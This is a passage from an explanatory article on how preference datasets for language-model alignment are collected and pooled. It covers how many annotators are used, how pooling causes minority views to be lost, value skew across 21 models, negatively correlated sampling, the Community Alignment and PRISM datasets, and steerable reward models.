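A group of ten people can also miss a minority view altogether. If 5% of the population holds a view, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten holds it (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). With 1,000 people, the chance is practically zero.

Real people are less consistent than this, and their judgements cover many subjects, so asking the same person again has some value. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, worked out how much. When m people give n judgements each, the error of a reward model depends on this quantity:

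(B + W/n) / m

W is the variation within each person's judgements and B is the variation between people. Collecting more judgements from the same people shrinks W/n but not B, so some error remains however many they give. In theory, the best use of a fixed budget is to get every judgement from a different person. If people agree, B is close to zero and only the total number of judgements matters.

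Some widely used datasets rely on a small number of people. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people, and 28 of them made most of the comparisons.

It also matters which people a developer hires. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs.

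### How pooling erases a minority

Many datasets keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, which here would discard the 300 judgements for the religious answer. Keeping all 1,000 helps less than one might expect. In theory, both DPO and reinforcement learning multiply the starting odds of the secular answer by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where β sets how strongly they hold the model to its starting point. With β = 0.1, a common setting, and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the final odds are:

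(0.7 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1

Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction, and it can make a model almost certain to give the answer that only 70% of the data favors.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and measured how well a reward model predicted the second group's choices. The model was right 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and 42.0%, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

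They then trained a separate reward model for each group and optimised the language model for whichever group it served worst. The second group preferred the new model's answers to the original's 60% of the time, compared with 52% when the groups' data was simply pooled in equal amounts and 45% when it was pooled at ten to one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that, even with this method, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority.

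Pooling doesn't always favour the majority either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference training amounts to a Borda count, in which an answer scores a point each time someone prefers it to another candidate. Suppose that 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A:

A: 60 × 2 = 120 points

B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points

C: 40 × 1 = 40 points

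B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. A would have won if C had not been among the candidates. The choice of candidate answers can therefore change what a model learns from the same people.

Some disagreement is also less serious than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. Asking people only for their favourite answer hides this. In the example above, the people who preferred A might also have accepted B.

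### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked a favourite from four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had chosen the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between.

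Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in data from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include individual autonomy and tolerance. A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice scored 0.5, and a choice at the traditional or survival end scored 0.

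People's average scores were spread widely around the middle in all five countries, and the countries looked much alike. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each and used GPT-4o to compare every answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models varied a little more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

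The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Without those cases, a typical person's score on each dimension is based on only three or four choices. Someone choosing at random would usually score about 0.2 from the middle, so some of the spread between people must be noise. The finding that models rarely offer a traditional answer is more reliable because it comes from many samples of each model.

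### Why similar candidates teach so little

Developers usually get candidate answers for a preference dataset by sampling a model several times, or by sampling several models. If all the candidates express the same values, people's choices can't show which values they prefer. A simple model of choice makes this clear. Let v be how religious an answer is, q its general quality and w how much a person cares about religion:

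probability of choosing A over B = σ(w(vA − vB) + qA − qB)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. If both answers are equally secular, vA − vB is zero and w drops out of the formula. A devout person and an atheist would then make the same choice, perhaps for the shorter or better-written answer. Even a million such comparisons would provide no information about w, though they would provide a lot about q.

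This is close to what happens in practice. When the researchers sampled four answers separately from one model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Making the choice of tokens more random didn't reliably help.

To solve this, they had one model write all four answers together and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, although the instruction mentioned neither kind.

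To test whether this improves learning, they took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and gave each prompt three different sets of candidates. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer closest to a target value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the same judge thought that the 8-billion-parameter model expressed the target value better after SFT and DPO than before, so 50% means no change:

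| Target value | One model, sampled separately | 21 models (PRISM's own answers) | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The first and last columns are almost directly comparable because the prompts, the model that wrote the answers and the amount of data were the same. Changing the instruction given to one model helped much more than using 21 models. Results were weaker when the researchers only put ten examples in the prompt instead of training the models. The varied candidates then made little difference for several values, and for survival values the smaller model did worse with them than with PRISM's answers.

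No people made the choices in this experiment, so it shows that a model can learn a value from varied candidates, but not that users would like the result. Zhang and colleagues also note that they tested only two dimensions and that the method may work less well for other kinds of preference.

### Community Alignment and PRISM

Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. In each comparison, people chose among four candidate answers to either a prepared prompt or one of their own. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

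PRISM is smaller than Community Alignment but covers more countries. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk to 21 models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and rate the answers on a sliding scale.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Conversations | 8,011 | roughly 58,000–117,000 |
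| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The range for Community Alignment's conversations is an estimate from its comparisons, since each conversation had two to four turns.

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but more than 40% were from the United States or Britain. That leaves at most 900 people for all the others, or about 12 per country, which is enough to show that a view exists but not to estimate how common it is. Community Alignment has hundreds of people per country, but every annotator needed some English, most had a university education, and 69% of the annotators in India were men. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

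Community Alignment's most useful feature is probably that different annotators judged some of the same prompts. When only one person judges each prompt, a developer can't easily tell whether two people's choices differ because they disagree or because they saw different prompts. A developer could also use the dataset to test the opening example directly, by training one model on 10,000 comparisons from 150 people and another on 10,000 from all 3,603, then seeing which one new users prefer. Zhang and colleagues leave training on the finished dataset to later work.

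Some evidence suggests that adding more people won't help if they judge the wrong things. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object that both datasets mostly record preferences between ordinary assistant answers rather than values. They trained models on preference pairs that language models had written from survey answers, using only 100 respondents per country. These models matched national scores on a separate measure of culture better than models trained on Community Alignment did. But that test compares averages, so it doesn't measure how well a model serves minorities within a country.

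### Following a framework or letting users steer

Even with perfect data about a population, developers still have to decide what the model should say when people disagree. Barreto and colleagues describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. Kirk and colleagues found the same problem with whole models. When Americans in PRISM chose from four models, they picked the most popular one only 45% of the time.

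A developer who chooses an ethical framework, as the NADA team did with Islamic ethics, needs a few experts instead of a cross-section of the public. But the developer can then no longer claim that the model represents its users. People who reject the framework will get answers they disagree with, and anything the experts overlook will affect all users.

The other option is a model that users can steer. Barreto and colleagues train a reward model to score a set of general features of an answer, then learn how much weight each user gives them:

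reward for one user = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

A new user only has to supply the weights by ranking about 30 pairs of answers. With ten rankings, the method predicted about 70% of a new user's choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten rankings in a prompt, did no better than chance. However, these were artificial users who liked or disliked 13 properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. Real moral views may be much harder to capture this way.

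Steering reduces the number of people needed because the developer no longer has to measure how common each view is, but the data still needs variety. The method worked better with more raters in the training data, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) proves that fast learning requires users who differ in all the ways that could change the best answer. If nobody in the data cares about religion, the reward model may never learn a feature for it, so a devout user would have nothing to adjust.

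Making a model steerable also means giving up a common standard. Kirk and colleagues warn that what people prefer may harm them or conflict with other people's interests, and they mention participants who wanted human-like models despite evidence of harm. A developer would still have to decide which norms users can't change, such as refusing to help poison a neighbour's dog, and teach those to every version of the model.
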